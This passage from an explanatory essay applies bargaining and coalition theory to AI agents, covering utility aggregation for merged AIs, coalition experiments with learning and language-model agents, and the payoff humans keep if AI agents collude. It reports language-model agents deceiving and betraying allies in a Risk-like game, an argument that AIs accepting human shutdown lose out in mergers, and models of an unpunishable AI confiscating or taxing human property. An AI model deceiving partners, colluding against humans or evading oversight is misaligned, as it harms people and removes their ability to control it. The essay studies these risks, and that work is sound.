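In both tosses, A has an even chance of a and B has an even chance of b. Neither agent cares which toss they take, so the joint agent must be indifferent too. Its utility for the original outcome must therefore equal its utility when only A gets a, plus its utility when only B gets b.

If B gets its worst outcome regardless, only A's preferences matter. Suppose A is indifferent between the actual outcome and a gamble that gives A its best outcome with probability a and its worst otherwise. The joint agent's utility is then wa, where w is a fixed number. Similarly, if A gets its worst outcome regardless, the joint agent's utility is ub, where b is the matching probability for B and u is also fixed. In general, the joint agent's utility is therefore wa + ub.

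*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI serving many people, and warns that any rule other than maximising a weighted sum of their utilities can lead the AI to choose an option that is worse for all of them than another it could have chosen. Suppose a joint agent maximises the expected product of A's and B's utilities. It can give each of them 0.4 for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. It will choose the certain 0.4, because the product after the toss is always 0. But A and B would both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each.

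The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so two AIs looking for a goal they can both accept have to agree on them. They don't have to settle whether the theorem supports utilitarianism, which critics dispute because the utility numbers describe choices between gambles and may not measure anyone's well-being.

### How a 60–40 goal can give one agent everything

Alexander's odds suggest weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If A's goal receives a share x of the resources and both agents value them linearly, the joint agent's utility is

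0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which is highest when x is 1. The joint agent gives A everything, and B would have done better by fighting. In Alexander's story, if a kilogram of metal makes as many paperclips as thumbtacks, the merged AI would make only paperclips. So the 60–40 mix he describes can't come from a 60–40 weighted sum.

Other weights don't solve the problem. Whichever agent has more than half the weight gets everything, and with equal weights the joint agent is indifferent between all divisions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), a paper about machines that serve several owners, lists such ties among the problems still to solve. Several policies may tie for best, and some of them may give an owner less than it would get without a deal. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly to break the ties.

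Three other arrangements give A and B what their odds suggest:

| Arrangement | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Weighted sum (0.6 and 0.4) | 1 | 0 |
| Dividing the resources 60–40 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lottery with a 60% chance that A's goal gets everything | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weighted Nash product | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Dividing the resources is the simplest, but it leaves two separate agents who may still need to guard against each other.

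The lottery suits a merged agent, which can draw once and then pursue the winning goal. It works badly if the first half of the resources is worth more to each agent than the second. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which half a cake is worth 20 to each of two people and a whole cake is worth 30. Tossing a coin for the whole cake is worth only 15 to each, so they should split it.

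The weighted Nash product, x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, is highest where 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6. Nash's own theory uses each side's gain over having no deal, so the product becomes (x − 0.48)^0.6 × (0.68 − x)^0.4, which is also highest at x = 0.6. To avoid the mistake with the certain 0.4, the agents have to apply the product once, to what each expects to get from a complete plan, and then build a successor to carry out that plan.

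### When one goal beats a division

Agents gain more from merging when they want different features of the same things. Suppose A and B have 100 planets between them. A wants observatories and B wants forests. A planet with only observatories is worth 1 to A, one with only forests is worth 1 to B, and one with both is worth 0.8 to each. Dividing the planets 60–40 gives A 60 and B 40, while putting observatories and forests on every planet gives each agent 80.

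Here a weighted sum works well. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a planet with both observatories and forests scores 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, while one with only observatories scores 0.6. The joint agent would drop the forests only if A's weight were above 0.8, so the agents have less reason to fight over the exact weights. But if observatories and forests interfered with each other, so that a shared planet was worth only 0.45 to each agent, the joint agent would again give A everything.

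The agents could also reach 80 each by trading, with A allowing forests on its planets in return for observatories on B's. Whether merging is better depends on Dai's comparison. A trade is easy to negotiate and check if one treaty covers all 100 planets and anyone can see the forests. Merging becomes more attractive when the agents would have to negotiate thousands of different exchanges and check each one.

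### Agents that disagree about the facts

Critch and Russell use the cake to show what happens when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake for them. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

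Both owners prefer the second policy, but a robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow it. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy, which nobody can improve for one owner without making it worse for the other, has to do two things:

- It uses each owner's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that owner.
- It multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to what the robot has observed.

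If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, giving her the whole cake would have scored 18, so the robot would have split it.

The weights can shift a lot over time. Suppose A expects a recurring event 60% of the time and B expects it 50% of the time. If it happens 60 times out of 100, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5. When the agents share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, and Harsanyi's weighted sum is the right goal.

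This result corrects a detail in Dai's proposal, which would average the agents' beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, a robot built that way would split the cake, and both owners would expect 20 instead of 27.

Still, "efficient" here means efficient according to each agent's own beliefs, and Alice and Bob can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth only 15 to each, less than splitting the cake. The theorem also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still disagrees. As Critch points out, an agent that knows its partner has seen useful evidence may prefer to trade for that evidence, perhaps by giving up some weight.

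The party that loses such a bet has a reason to abandon the deal. Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to honour them after the bets are settled. A joint successor that already holds all the resources would not depend on that willingness.

### Two against one

With three agents, two may merge to face the third together. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, a war destroys 20% of the resources, and a merged pair would beat the remaining agent with probability 0.9. The pair can then expect 72% of the original resources from a war, and the third agent 8%. An equal peaceful division would give any two agents only 67% between them.

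No other division prevents this. Each pair would need at least 0.72, so the three pairs' shares would have to add up to at least 3 × 0.72 = 2.16. They add up to only 2, because each agent belongs to two pairs. The core is therefore empty, even though peace would save a fifth of the resources. If a merged pair's chance of winning were below about 83%, the equal division would be stable.

A and B can profit from merging without starting a war. If they bargain with C as a single agent and the two sides share the savings from peace equally, the merged pair gets 0.82 and C gets 0.18.

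Like common ownership, merging ends the cycle of rival offers, because C no longer has a separate B to tempt away. Every agent therefore has a reason to merge before the others do. (A later section covers the majority game, in which any two of three agents can take everything.)

The weights can create the opposite incentive, to wait. If the merged agent later admits C as an equal partner, C's goal gets half the weight and A's and B's goals get a quarter each, so an agent that expects such terms should join last. Giving each goal a third would remove that incentive, but the merged pair has no reason to agree if it can get 0.82 by threatening C.

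Merging might therefore stop before it produces the single AI that Dai predicted. In notes on Alexander's essay, *The Hour I First Believed*, a reader points out that two superintelligences might make a value handshake only with each other. Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. They might need a trusted third party to check the rewriting, so the process could stop when only two groups were left.

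### Can agents merge at all?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that agents have utility functions, but AI systems may not have any in a form that they could read out and combine. The 2023 forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* makes this objection and compares AIs that read each other's source code to humans who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

Defenders of merging reply that agents could combine their goals without writing them down. They could negotiate how a successor should behave and train it accordingly, or find the parts of their networks that rank outcomes and train the successor on a weighted average of the two rankings. Nobody knows whether either method would preserve the agents' goals well enough for them to risk everything on it. Some defenders add that AIs with clear, separable goals would merge and outcompete the rest. This argument depends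 on such AIs being roughly as capable as the others.

Checking the successor is also difficult. The agents could build it where both can watch, then transfer their resources a little at a time, so that an agent that backs out halfway gains little. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. But if the successor is a neural network, watching its construction may not reveal its goal. And since software is easy to copy, an agent could keep a copy of itself and some hidden resources outside the deal.

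Human control could also prevent a merger. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it probably could not merge with an AI that doesn't, because the second AI would be putting its resources under those humans' control. If merging brings a large advantage, AIs that accept human control would be at a disadvantage, which Dai considers a problem for safety methods that rely on such control.

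### Threats and secrets

If weights or shares depend on strength, agents have a reason to arm. Suppose A and B will divide the resources in proportion to their chances of winning, and B can raise its chance from 0.4 to 0.5 by spending 5% of the total on weapons. B would then get half of 0.95, or 0.475, instead of 0.4. If A spends another 5% to restore the old odds, A gets 0.54 and B gets 0.36, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 if neither had armed.

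They could avoid this waste by bargaining based on the weapons each could build, without building them. But they would have to agree on what each could build, and Critch warns that parties may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal.

B could also threaten to make a war more destructive. If a war would destroy 60% of the resources, A could expect 0.24 from it and B 0.16. Sharing the savings from peace equally would then give B 0.46, up from 0.42. Dividing the resources in proportion to their odds of winning would still give B 0.4, so B would gain nothing from this threat under that rule, although it could still gain by building weapons.

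Alexander assumes that both AIs know and agree on the odds. If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, and A thinks it would win with probability 0.8 while B puts its own chance at 0.6, they expect 0.64 and 0.48 from fighting. These add up to 1.12, which is more than the total available, so no division can satisfy both. At that level of destruction, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.25.

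Sharing information would bring the estimates closer, but an agent that reveals a secret weapon gives the other a chance to prepare for it. B could promise A a larger share if a neutral inspector confirms that the weapon works, but just by asking for the inspection, A would reveal that it has something to hide. They also couldn't settle the disagreement with a bet like Alice and Bob's, because if they make peace, nobody finds out who would have won. They could simulate the war instead, but they would first have to agree on the simulation and its inputs.

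## Do learning and language-model agents form stable coalitions?

Coalition theory describes agents that know what each group can earn and choose accordingly. Programs that learn by trial and error may never discover which partners suit them, and language models may answer the same question differently at different times. Researchers have therefore tested both kinds of agent in games where the agents must find their own partners.

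### Learners that bargain over a prize

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained groups of five agents on weighted voting games. A team wins a fixed prize if its members' weights add up to at least 15. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the prize. If every member accepts, the deal is binding and the game ends. If anyone refuses, either the game ends and nobody wins anything, or a new proposer is chosen.

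In one of their examples, five agents have weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Any three agents can win, and so can four of the ten pairs. The Shapley value gives the agent with weight 9 about 32% of the prize, those with weights 8 and 7 about 23% each, the one with weight 6 about 15%, and the one with weight 5 about 7%. The core is empty because no agent has a veto.

After 500,000 practice games, the agents' average winnings were close to their Shapley values in most of the games tested. Where power was very unequal, strong agents earned more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the Shapley value predicts. This difference more likely comes from the bargaining rules, or from the difficulty of learning while the other agents are learning too, than from agents misjudging their own bargaining power. A small neural network learned to predict the Shapley values accurately, and the pattern did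 not change when the researchers told the agents their values.

In a second version, the agents moved around a grid to meet their partners. Their winnings again tracked the Shapley value, but the strongest agent's share dropped when it started far from the meeting places, because the others could close a deal before it arrived. A characteristic function does not account for such distances.

All these figures are averages over thousands of games. In any single game, the agents outside the winning team get nothing. The results therefore fit the interpretation of the Shapley value as what an agent can expect to receive before bargaining starts. They don't show that the teams were stable, because each game ended with the first accepted deal, so nobody could lure a member away with a better offer.

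Alliances are harder to learn when agents can't make binding agreements. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which three players each choose one of two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets a third of the prize. If one player chooses differently, that player gets nothing and the other two get half each.

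Suppose one player always chooses the first action. The other two could ally against it by both choosing the second, which would give them half each. But an agent that switches alone gets nothing, while one that stays with the first action gets a half if its partner switches and a third if it doesn't, so staying is never worse than switching. Unless they started out allied, the learning agents drifted back to the first action.

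Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with a fixed total payoff. In 54% of them, one player's fixed behaviour could leave the other two in a dilemma, where both would gain by cooperating but temptation, fear or both discouraged them from doing so. In a toy model of economic competition, agents that could sign contracts with one another did better than agents that could not.

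### Language models that choose their teams

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, gave the choice of partners to language models. Their main experiment has six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each agent has a score for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A team of k agents is worth

v(S) = (average of the team's best score in each skill) − 0.15 × k^1.3,

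where the second term stands for the cost of coordination. Members split this value equally, so the game is hedonic.

The agents form teams to answer a question. In each round, they say whether they would prefer a different team, and one of them moves. The episode ends when nobody wants to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers then ask every agent three times about each team it could join and take the majority answer. If no agent wants to move, they count the partition as Nash stable.

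The researchers ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions, or 2,400 in all. Chain of thought means asking the model to reason step by step. Their own protocol, Coalition-of-Thought, has the model list each team's skills, look for gaps and overlaps, and estimate performance and then coordination costs before stating a preference.

| Condition | Nash stable | Same answer when asked again | Accuracy on the questions |
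|---|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28.3% | – | 58% |
| Plain prompt | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Each agent joins the team that pays it most | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority vote over several chains of thought | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

With Coalition-of-Thought, the most stable groups were less accurate than mixed groups. Groups made up only of Claude agents were stable in 81.2% of episodes and answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 73.2% and 81% for mixed groups. Stability fell as groups grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

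It is not entirely clear which games the headline rates cover. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives the same 41.8%, 58.4% and 73.2% as totals over games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. That conflicts with the paper's six-agent design and with its separate rates for four and eight agents.

### Preferences that change when the question is repeated

Under the plain prompt, the models gave the same answer to a repeated comparison only 64% of the time, even with randomness set as low as possible. Choosing between two teams by coin toss would give the same answer half the time. Under Coalition-of-Thought, raising the randomness setting to 1 reduced agreement from 86% to 51% and stability from 73.2% to 41.5%.

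Across the conditions, stability rises almost linearly with consistency. Part of this is built into the measurement, because an agent that answers erratically is more likely to say at some point in the final check that it would rather be elsewhere. Still, a partition cannot settle while its members keep changing their preferences. If agents' answers are consistently wrong, they settle in teams that serve them badly.

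### Why the existence theorem does not apply

A hedonic game may have no stable partition, as the earlier example of X, Y and Z showed. In a two-agent example from Guo and colleagues, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25. As a pair they earn 0.63, or about 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one then gains by leaving, so they never reach a stable partition.

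Their first theorem rules out such chases when several conditions hold. One is that any move that benefits the mover also raises the teams' total value. If agents make only such moves, the total keeps rising. It can't rise forever, so the agents eventually stop at a stable partition.

The argument also requires agents that can tell a better team from a worse one. The researchers estimated each model's choice error, roughly the difference in value below which its choices become unreliable, at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. They put the smallest difference between two teams' values to the same agent at about 0.08. The theorem requires a choice error below half of that, or 0.04, and the models' errors were 3.5 to 5.5 times that limit. A stable partition may still exist, but the theorem does not guarantee that the models will find one.

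A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability instead. The researchers counted about 15 comparisons per game, of which 5 were close. With 86% consistency on the close ones and 98% on the rest, the bound is

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The last factor is the probability that consistent agents reach a stable partition, which the researchers estimated from their episodes. Using the theorem's minimum for that factor, about 0.38, would lower the bound to 14%. The observed 73.2% is well above both bounds, but most results would exceed them, so this is a weak test of the theory. A related bound in the thesis subtracts the sum of the agents' error probabilities from 1. Guo puts the error probability at 0.157 for GPT-4, so with seven or more such agents the bound is negative and provides no guarantee.

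### What did the stability test measure?

The value formula raises a larger problem. With the published scores, each of the six agents is worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone. The formula subtracts about 0.37 from a pair's value for coordination, so even the best pair is worth only 0.38, or 0.19 per member. Teams of three do worse, and teams of four or more have negative value. By the formula, every agent should work alone whatever the others do, so the only Nash-stable partition is six separate agents.

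The experimental results don't match the formula. With Coalition-of-Thought, the six agents formed 2.8 teams on average, so at least half of the partitions counted as stable must have contained a team whose members would have gained by leaving, according to the formula. Only one of the 203 possible partitions of six agents is stable by the formula, yet 28.3% of the random partitions passed the stability test. The rule that moves each agent to the team offering it the highest payoff should always have ended with every agent alone, but its partitions passed only 52.1% of the time.

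The test asked the agents what they wanted rather than calculating what they would gain, so the 73.2% stability rate means that in about three quarters of episodes no agent said it wanted to move. The agents may have had good reasons to stay, since a team with more skills can answer more questions, and the formula may exaggerate the cost of coordination. The researchers chose the form of that cost and tuned its two constants, and other constants gave stability rates between 68.5% and 75.3%. But if the formula is wrong, it can't be used to show that the teams were good for their members.

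The gap of 0.08 doesn't follow from the published scores either. The formula gives the first GPT-4 agent 0.182 in a pair with the second and 0.185 in a pair with the first Claude agent, a difference of only 0.003. On those numbers, even a far more accurate model would fail the theorem's condition.

All three models date from 2024. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to answer more consistently and so form stable teams more often. This is plausible, but they did not test any newer models. Their rates are most useful for comparing ways of prompting the same models.

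### Alliances without enforcement

More recent models play *Cooperate to Compete*, a conquest game based on *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Each player sees only its own territories and their neighbours. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with one opponent. Players can also send troops to strengthen an opponent's territory. They can promise anything, but the rules don't enforce promises.

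In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 82 games in which one person played against three AI agents, then replayed the same starting positions with only AI players. The "reference agents" below are an average over six models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and the last column is for the strongest of them.

| | Humans | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
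| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations involving deception | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The humans won about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but bargained very differently. They walked away from more negotiations, and they obtained almost six promises of troops for each one they gave. Gemini gave nearly twice as many as it received. (For the share of human negotiations that ended in a deal, the paper has 73.5% in its introduction and its detailed results, but 83.5% at one point in the text. The lower figure is probably right, since it appears twice and the results table gives it a margin of error. Either way, the humans closed fewer deals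 than the models.)

According to the paper's abstract, humans are significantly less reliable partners than the AI agents, but the evidence is clear only in the comparison with Gemini. The difference between 65.4% and 70.2% could easily be chance.

Gemini kept more of its promises than the humans did, yet it deceived opponents in almost a third of its negotiations. A player can do both by keeping the exact terms of a deal while hiding why it wants them. In one game, an agent playing Yellow concealed from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with Blue, and won by betraying it on turn 17. To measure deception, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read the agents' private reasons for each message and judge whether they were misleading someone. Human players left no such record, so we don't know whether they deceived opponents more or less often.

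### Does it pay to be a reliable ally?

The researchers then changed one agent's instructions or options at a time, over 162 starting positions. The unchanged reference agents won 22.2% of games, while an agent that could not negotiate won 12.3%. Its three opponents could still make deals among themselves, so the difference measures how much less often an agent wins when it is left out of everyone else's alliances.

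An agent told to stick to a single partner kept more of its promises (77.0%, up from 70.6%) and deceived its opponents in fewer negotiations (7.4%, down from 21.1%). It won fewer games (16.7%), though the drop could be due to chance. Agents told to drive harder bargains won 30.9% of games, as did those told to ask for more troops. Agents told to deceive when necessary did so in 83.0% of negotiations, kept 62.2% of their promises and won 32.7% of games.

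None of these differences in win rate would be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five changes at once, so the exact gains are uncertain. It makes sense that deception would help in this game. Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end, and no record of a betrayal carries over to the next game. The deceivers also faced language models that accepted nearly every deal. Deception might be less effective against opponents who refused more offers or met the same agents again.

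The human results also come from a narrow sample of 40 students and faculty at one university, some of whom played up to six games. These participants don't represent professional negotiators, who might well bargain harder or value their reputations more.

According to O'Neill and colleagues, the closest earlier games used *Diplomacy*, a board game of shifting alliances in which skill at planning moves matters more than skill at dealing with other players. Guo and colleagues describe two 2025 studies in which a language model observes or assists a coalition but is not a member. Kulkarni and others used language models to detect alliances in *Diplomacy* from what the players wrote, and Briman, Shapiro and Talmon had a language model draft compromises that groups could unite behind. In a third 2025 study, Huynh and others had language models play in groups of two or three, which they considered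 too small to show how coalitions form.

### Stability, division and promises

A coalition can fail because a member finds a better team, the members can't agree on shares, or somebody breaks a promise. Each of the main experiments allows only some of these failures.

| Experiment | Can members leave for another team? | Who sets the shares? | Can agents break a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachrach and colleagues | Not after a deal | The agents, by bargaining | No |
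| Guo and colleagues | Yes, one per round | A formula, equally | There are no deals to break |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Yes, at any time | Nobody, since one player wins | Yes |

The evidence on stability shows that better prompting makes 2024 language models less likely to ask for a different team, but it doesn't show that they would refuse a better offer or even recognise one.

The evidence on how agents divide winnings is stronger for trained learners, whose average winnings come close to the Shapley value when deals are binding. For language models, the evidence comes mostly from the Shapley-Coop tests described earlier, in which no smaller group could leave and earn money by itself.

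Newer models keep roughly 70% to 78% of the promises they make in a game that rewards betrayal. An alliance that depends on several such promises is much less secure than any one of them. If each promise is kept independently with probability 0.7, three promises are all kept only about a third of the time.

The game of A, B and C would test all three at once. Language models would bargain over the 120 they can earn together, any two could sign a separate deal, and each agent would then have to do the agreed work and make the agreed payments. The core would be the benchmark for stability and the Shapley value the benchmark for division, while the payments would show which agents kept their agreements.

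## What could humans claim if AI agents combined?

In the three-player majority game, any two players can secure 1 to divide between them, all three together also get 1, and a player alone gets nothing. Leaving one player out therefore doesn't reduce the total, unlike in the game of A, B and C, where all three together earn more than any pair. Suppose two of the players are AI agents, A and B, with goals of their own, and the third is a human, H.

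The core of this game is empty because no way to split the total payoff of 1 gives every pair the 1 it could earn by leaving. Any pair could form an exclusionary coalition, whose members gain by keeping someone else out of the agreement.

### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution still gives answers here. One division dominates another if some coalition can secure it without help and every member of that coalition gets more from it. A set of divisions is stable if it meets two conditions:

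- No division in the set dominates another division in the set.
- For every division outside the set, some division in the set dominates it.

Robert Aumann's *Lectures on Game Theory* criticises the core for counting objections that are themselves unstable. The definition of a stable set counts only objections that lead back into the set.

One stable set of the majority game contains the three divisions in which two players get ½ each and the third gets nothing. Switching from one of these divisions to another benefits only one player, who can't win anything alone. In any other division, at least two players get less than ½, and both would do better by forming a pair and splitting the total equally.

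The game also has discriminatory stable sets, in which two players fix the outsider's share. If A and B fix H's share at some c below ½, the set contains every way of dividing the remaining 1 − c between A and B. Within the set, H's share never changes and A can gain only at B's expense, so no pair would agree to a change. If a division outside the set gives H more than c, A and B can both gain by cutting H's share back to c. If it gives H less than c, H can take c and offer the worse-paid agent 1 − c. That agent has at most ½, and 1 − c is more than ½, so both gain.

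An outsider can make an attractive offer and still be left out of the coalition. Suppose c is 0 and A and B have ½ each. H offers A 0.7 and would keep 0.3. B would then get nothing, but can offer A 0.75 and keep 0.25. H is excluded again, and the only lasting effect is that B gives A a larger share.

Nothing in the characteristic function prevented B from joining H instead. The *Lectures* interpret each stable set as a possible form of social organisation, and the outsider as someone the others ostracise by common consent. The characteristic function doesn't determine who the outsider is or how much the outsider gets. H would get nothing if c were 0 and more than an equal third if c were 0.4, but would have no say in the matter either way.

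Owen (1970), in *The Four-Person Constant-Sum Games; Discriminatory Solutions on the Main Diagonal*, notes that every four-person constant-sum game also has discriminatory solutions of this kind. (In a constant-sum game, the value of any coalition and the value of everyone outside it add up to the same total.) Owen catalogues seven types for games with three interchangeable players and a fourth whose share is fixed, which could describe three similar AI agents and one human.

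### What would give humans a veto?

H's position is weak because A and B can do without H. They couldn't leave out a veto player, whom every coalition needs. The earlier rule for weighted voting games was that a core exists only if there is a veto player. According to *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014), this rule holds for any game in which every coalition is worth either 0 or 1 and adding members never lowers a coalition's value.

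Humans would have a veto if they controlled something that every group of AI agents needed and could not make, buy or seize. In 2026, people still build the chip factories and run the power stations that AI systems depend on. A veto could also be legal, for example if banks released money only with a human's approval. Humans would lose these vetoes if AI agents became able to run the factories themselves and ignore the approval requirement.

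Humans would also have to hold the veto as a group. If either of two power companies can supply the agents, neither company has a veto, and the agents can use each company's offer to bargain with the other.

Even a veto does not guarantee H a large share. If H can produce 1 with either A or B, and the agents produce nothing without H, the game is the earlier market with one buyer and two sellers. The core gives everything to H, the buyer. But in one stable set, A and B always receive equal amounts, and H's share ranges from 0 to 1. The *Lectures* interpret this as a cartel, like the pact between sellers described earlier.

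### One human and several agents

Most cases lie between a veto and the majority game. Suppose a human can produce a value of 1 with any one of k AI agents, and further agents add nothing. Without the human, all k agents together can produce a value of r, where r is between 0 and 1, but any smaller group of agents produces nothing. The closer r is to 1, the more replaceable the human is.

In a random joining order, the human is equally likely to arrive after 0, 1, 2 or any other number of agents up to k. Arriving first, the human adds nothing. Arriving last, the human adds 1 − r, and in each of the k − 1 positions between, the human adds 1. The human's Shapley value is therefore

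[(k − 1) + (1 − r)] / (k + 1) = (k − r)/(k + 1).

With four separate agents and r at 0.9, the human's value is 3.1/5 = 0.62, and each agent gets 0.095. If the four agents bind themselves into a single bloc, k becomes 1, the human's value falls to 0.1/2 = 0.05, and each agent's share rises to about 0.24. The agents can also combine partially, for instance into two pairs.

| Agents bargain as | Human's value, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
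|---|---|---|---|
| Four players | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Three players | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Two players | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| One bloc | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The last merger, which leaves the human with no rival bloc to turn to, lowers the human's value the most. When r is 0.9, going from four players to two lowers it by 0.25, and going from two to one lowers it by another 0.32.

The human share under the nucleolus drops similarly, from about 0.49 against four separate agents to 0.05 against one bloc. Competition among humans would reduce their share a little further. If either of two humans could do the job, their combined Shapley value would be about 0.61 against separate agents and 0.03 against a bloc.

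### Buying one agent off

The agents gain by combining, but the human can break up their coalition. With two or more agents and r above 0, the core is empty. The human and any one agent can produce 1, so a division in the core would have to give each such pair everything and the other agents nothing. Since this holds for every pair, every agent would get nothing. But then the agents could do better by leaving together and earning r.

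Suppose the full amount is $100 and the bloc has secured $95, or $23.75 for each of its four agents, leaving the human with $5. If the human worked with a single agent instead, the two would have $100 to share, and the human could offer that agent up to $95 and still keep $5. To make every such offer unattractive, the bloc would need a penalty for defecting of at least $71.25, three times an agent's share.

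How much humans could claim depends on which agreements the parties can make binding. If the human can sign enforceable contracts with individual agents, but the agents can't bind one another, the human can exploit their rivalry. If the agents can bind themselves and the human can't reliably promise payment, their bloc is likely to hold. Code could enforce the bloc's penalties if the agents had enough money to deposit.

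Agents that share a single goal don't need deposits. $95 held by one agent serves that goal no better than $95 spread across four, so the human can't use money to tempt one of them to defect. The next section looks at whether AI systems take one another's side.

### When the AI is too strong to punish

The analysis so far has assumed that nobody can simply take what a human owns. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI system that might do so. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc that humans own, which it can buy or steal. Thompson asks what would stop it from stealing everything, starting with the case most favourable to humans.

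In that case, a government can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity. The AI gains more from stealing than from buying if humans don't respond, and less if they do. Humans will respond only if they would lose less by responding than by accepting the theft. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 6 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, the AI steals.

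Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. Humans can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can take everything now and lose future income when people leave, or take a limited amount every year and keep them. Let S be its gain from taking everything, T its yearly gain from taking a limited amount, and s its yearly income after people have left. It values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's. It holds back when

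δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI holds back if δ is at least ½. Even then, humans lose something every year, because the AI never chooses to pay for what it can take.

Escape becomes impossible if one AI far outgrows the others or if the AIs collude. Thompson argues that even then a patient AI would tax people instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing. The economist Mancur Olson called this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. The condition for taxing is the same inequality, with s now standing for the AI's income after people have cut production. Such an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more.

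Without rivals, though, the AI can probably tax more heavily. If it could take 8 a year without discouraging production, it would need a δ of only ¼ to prefer taxation, but humans would keep less. Avoiding complete confiscation is a low standard, and Thompson accepts that the argument also covers slavery, in which an owner keeps workers healthy because healthy workers produce more.

In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take the zinc, so it has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 8 to the AI on delivery, and the AI can earn 6 by ignoring people and doing something else. The AI pays in advance if waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than a quarter. Thompson adapts this model from Peter Leeson's study of trade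 with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

The credit model leaves out some temptations. In it, people gain the same from the advance whether they deliver the zinc or produce nothing, except that the AI punishes those who produce nothing by taking what little they have. If the zinc cost enough to produce, people would default, and the AI would have no reason to pay them. The model also assumes that the AI can't force people to work.

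Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if sanctions, exit and patience all fail. Of these three, coalitions matter most for exit. Buying off one agent, as the human can in the game above, is a form of exit, and a binding agreement among the AIs prevents it. Thompson says humans could lose this protection if the AIs collude, but does not model whether they would.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

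Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that, by default, humans and AI systems with incompatible goals face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can, so that both sides have more to lose from conflict. They defend these rights as protection for humans, regardless of the AI systems' welfare. They think a right against needless harm, like those some animals have, would do little for human safety.

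Invented payoffs can illustrate the effect of trade. Suppose peace gives each side 5, and attacking a side that holds back gives the attacker 6 and the victim 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Attacking is better whatever the other side does. If enforceable trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 8, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that holds back while the other attacks gets 0 instead of 2, so peace also requires each side to believe that the other expects it.

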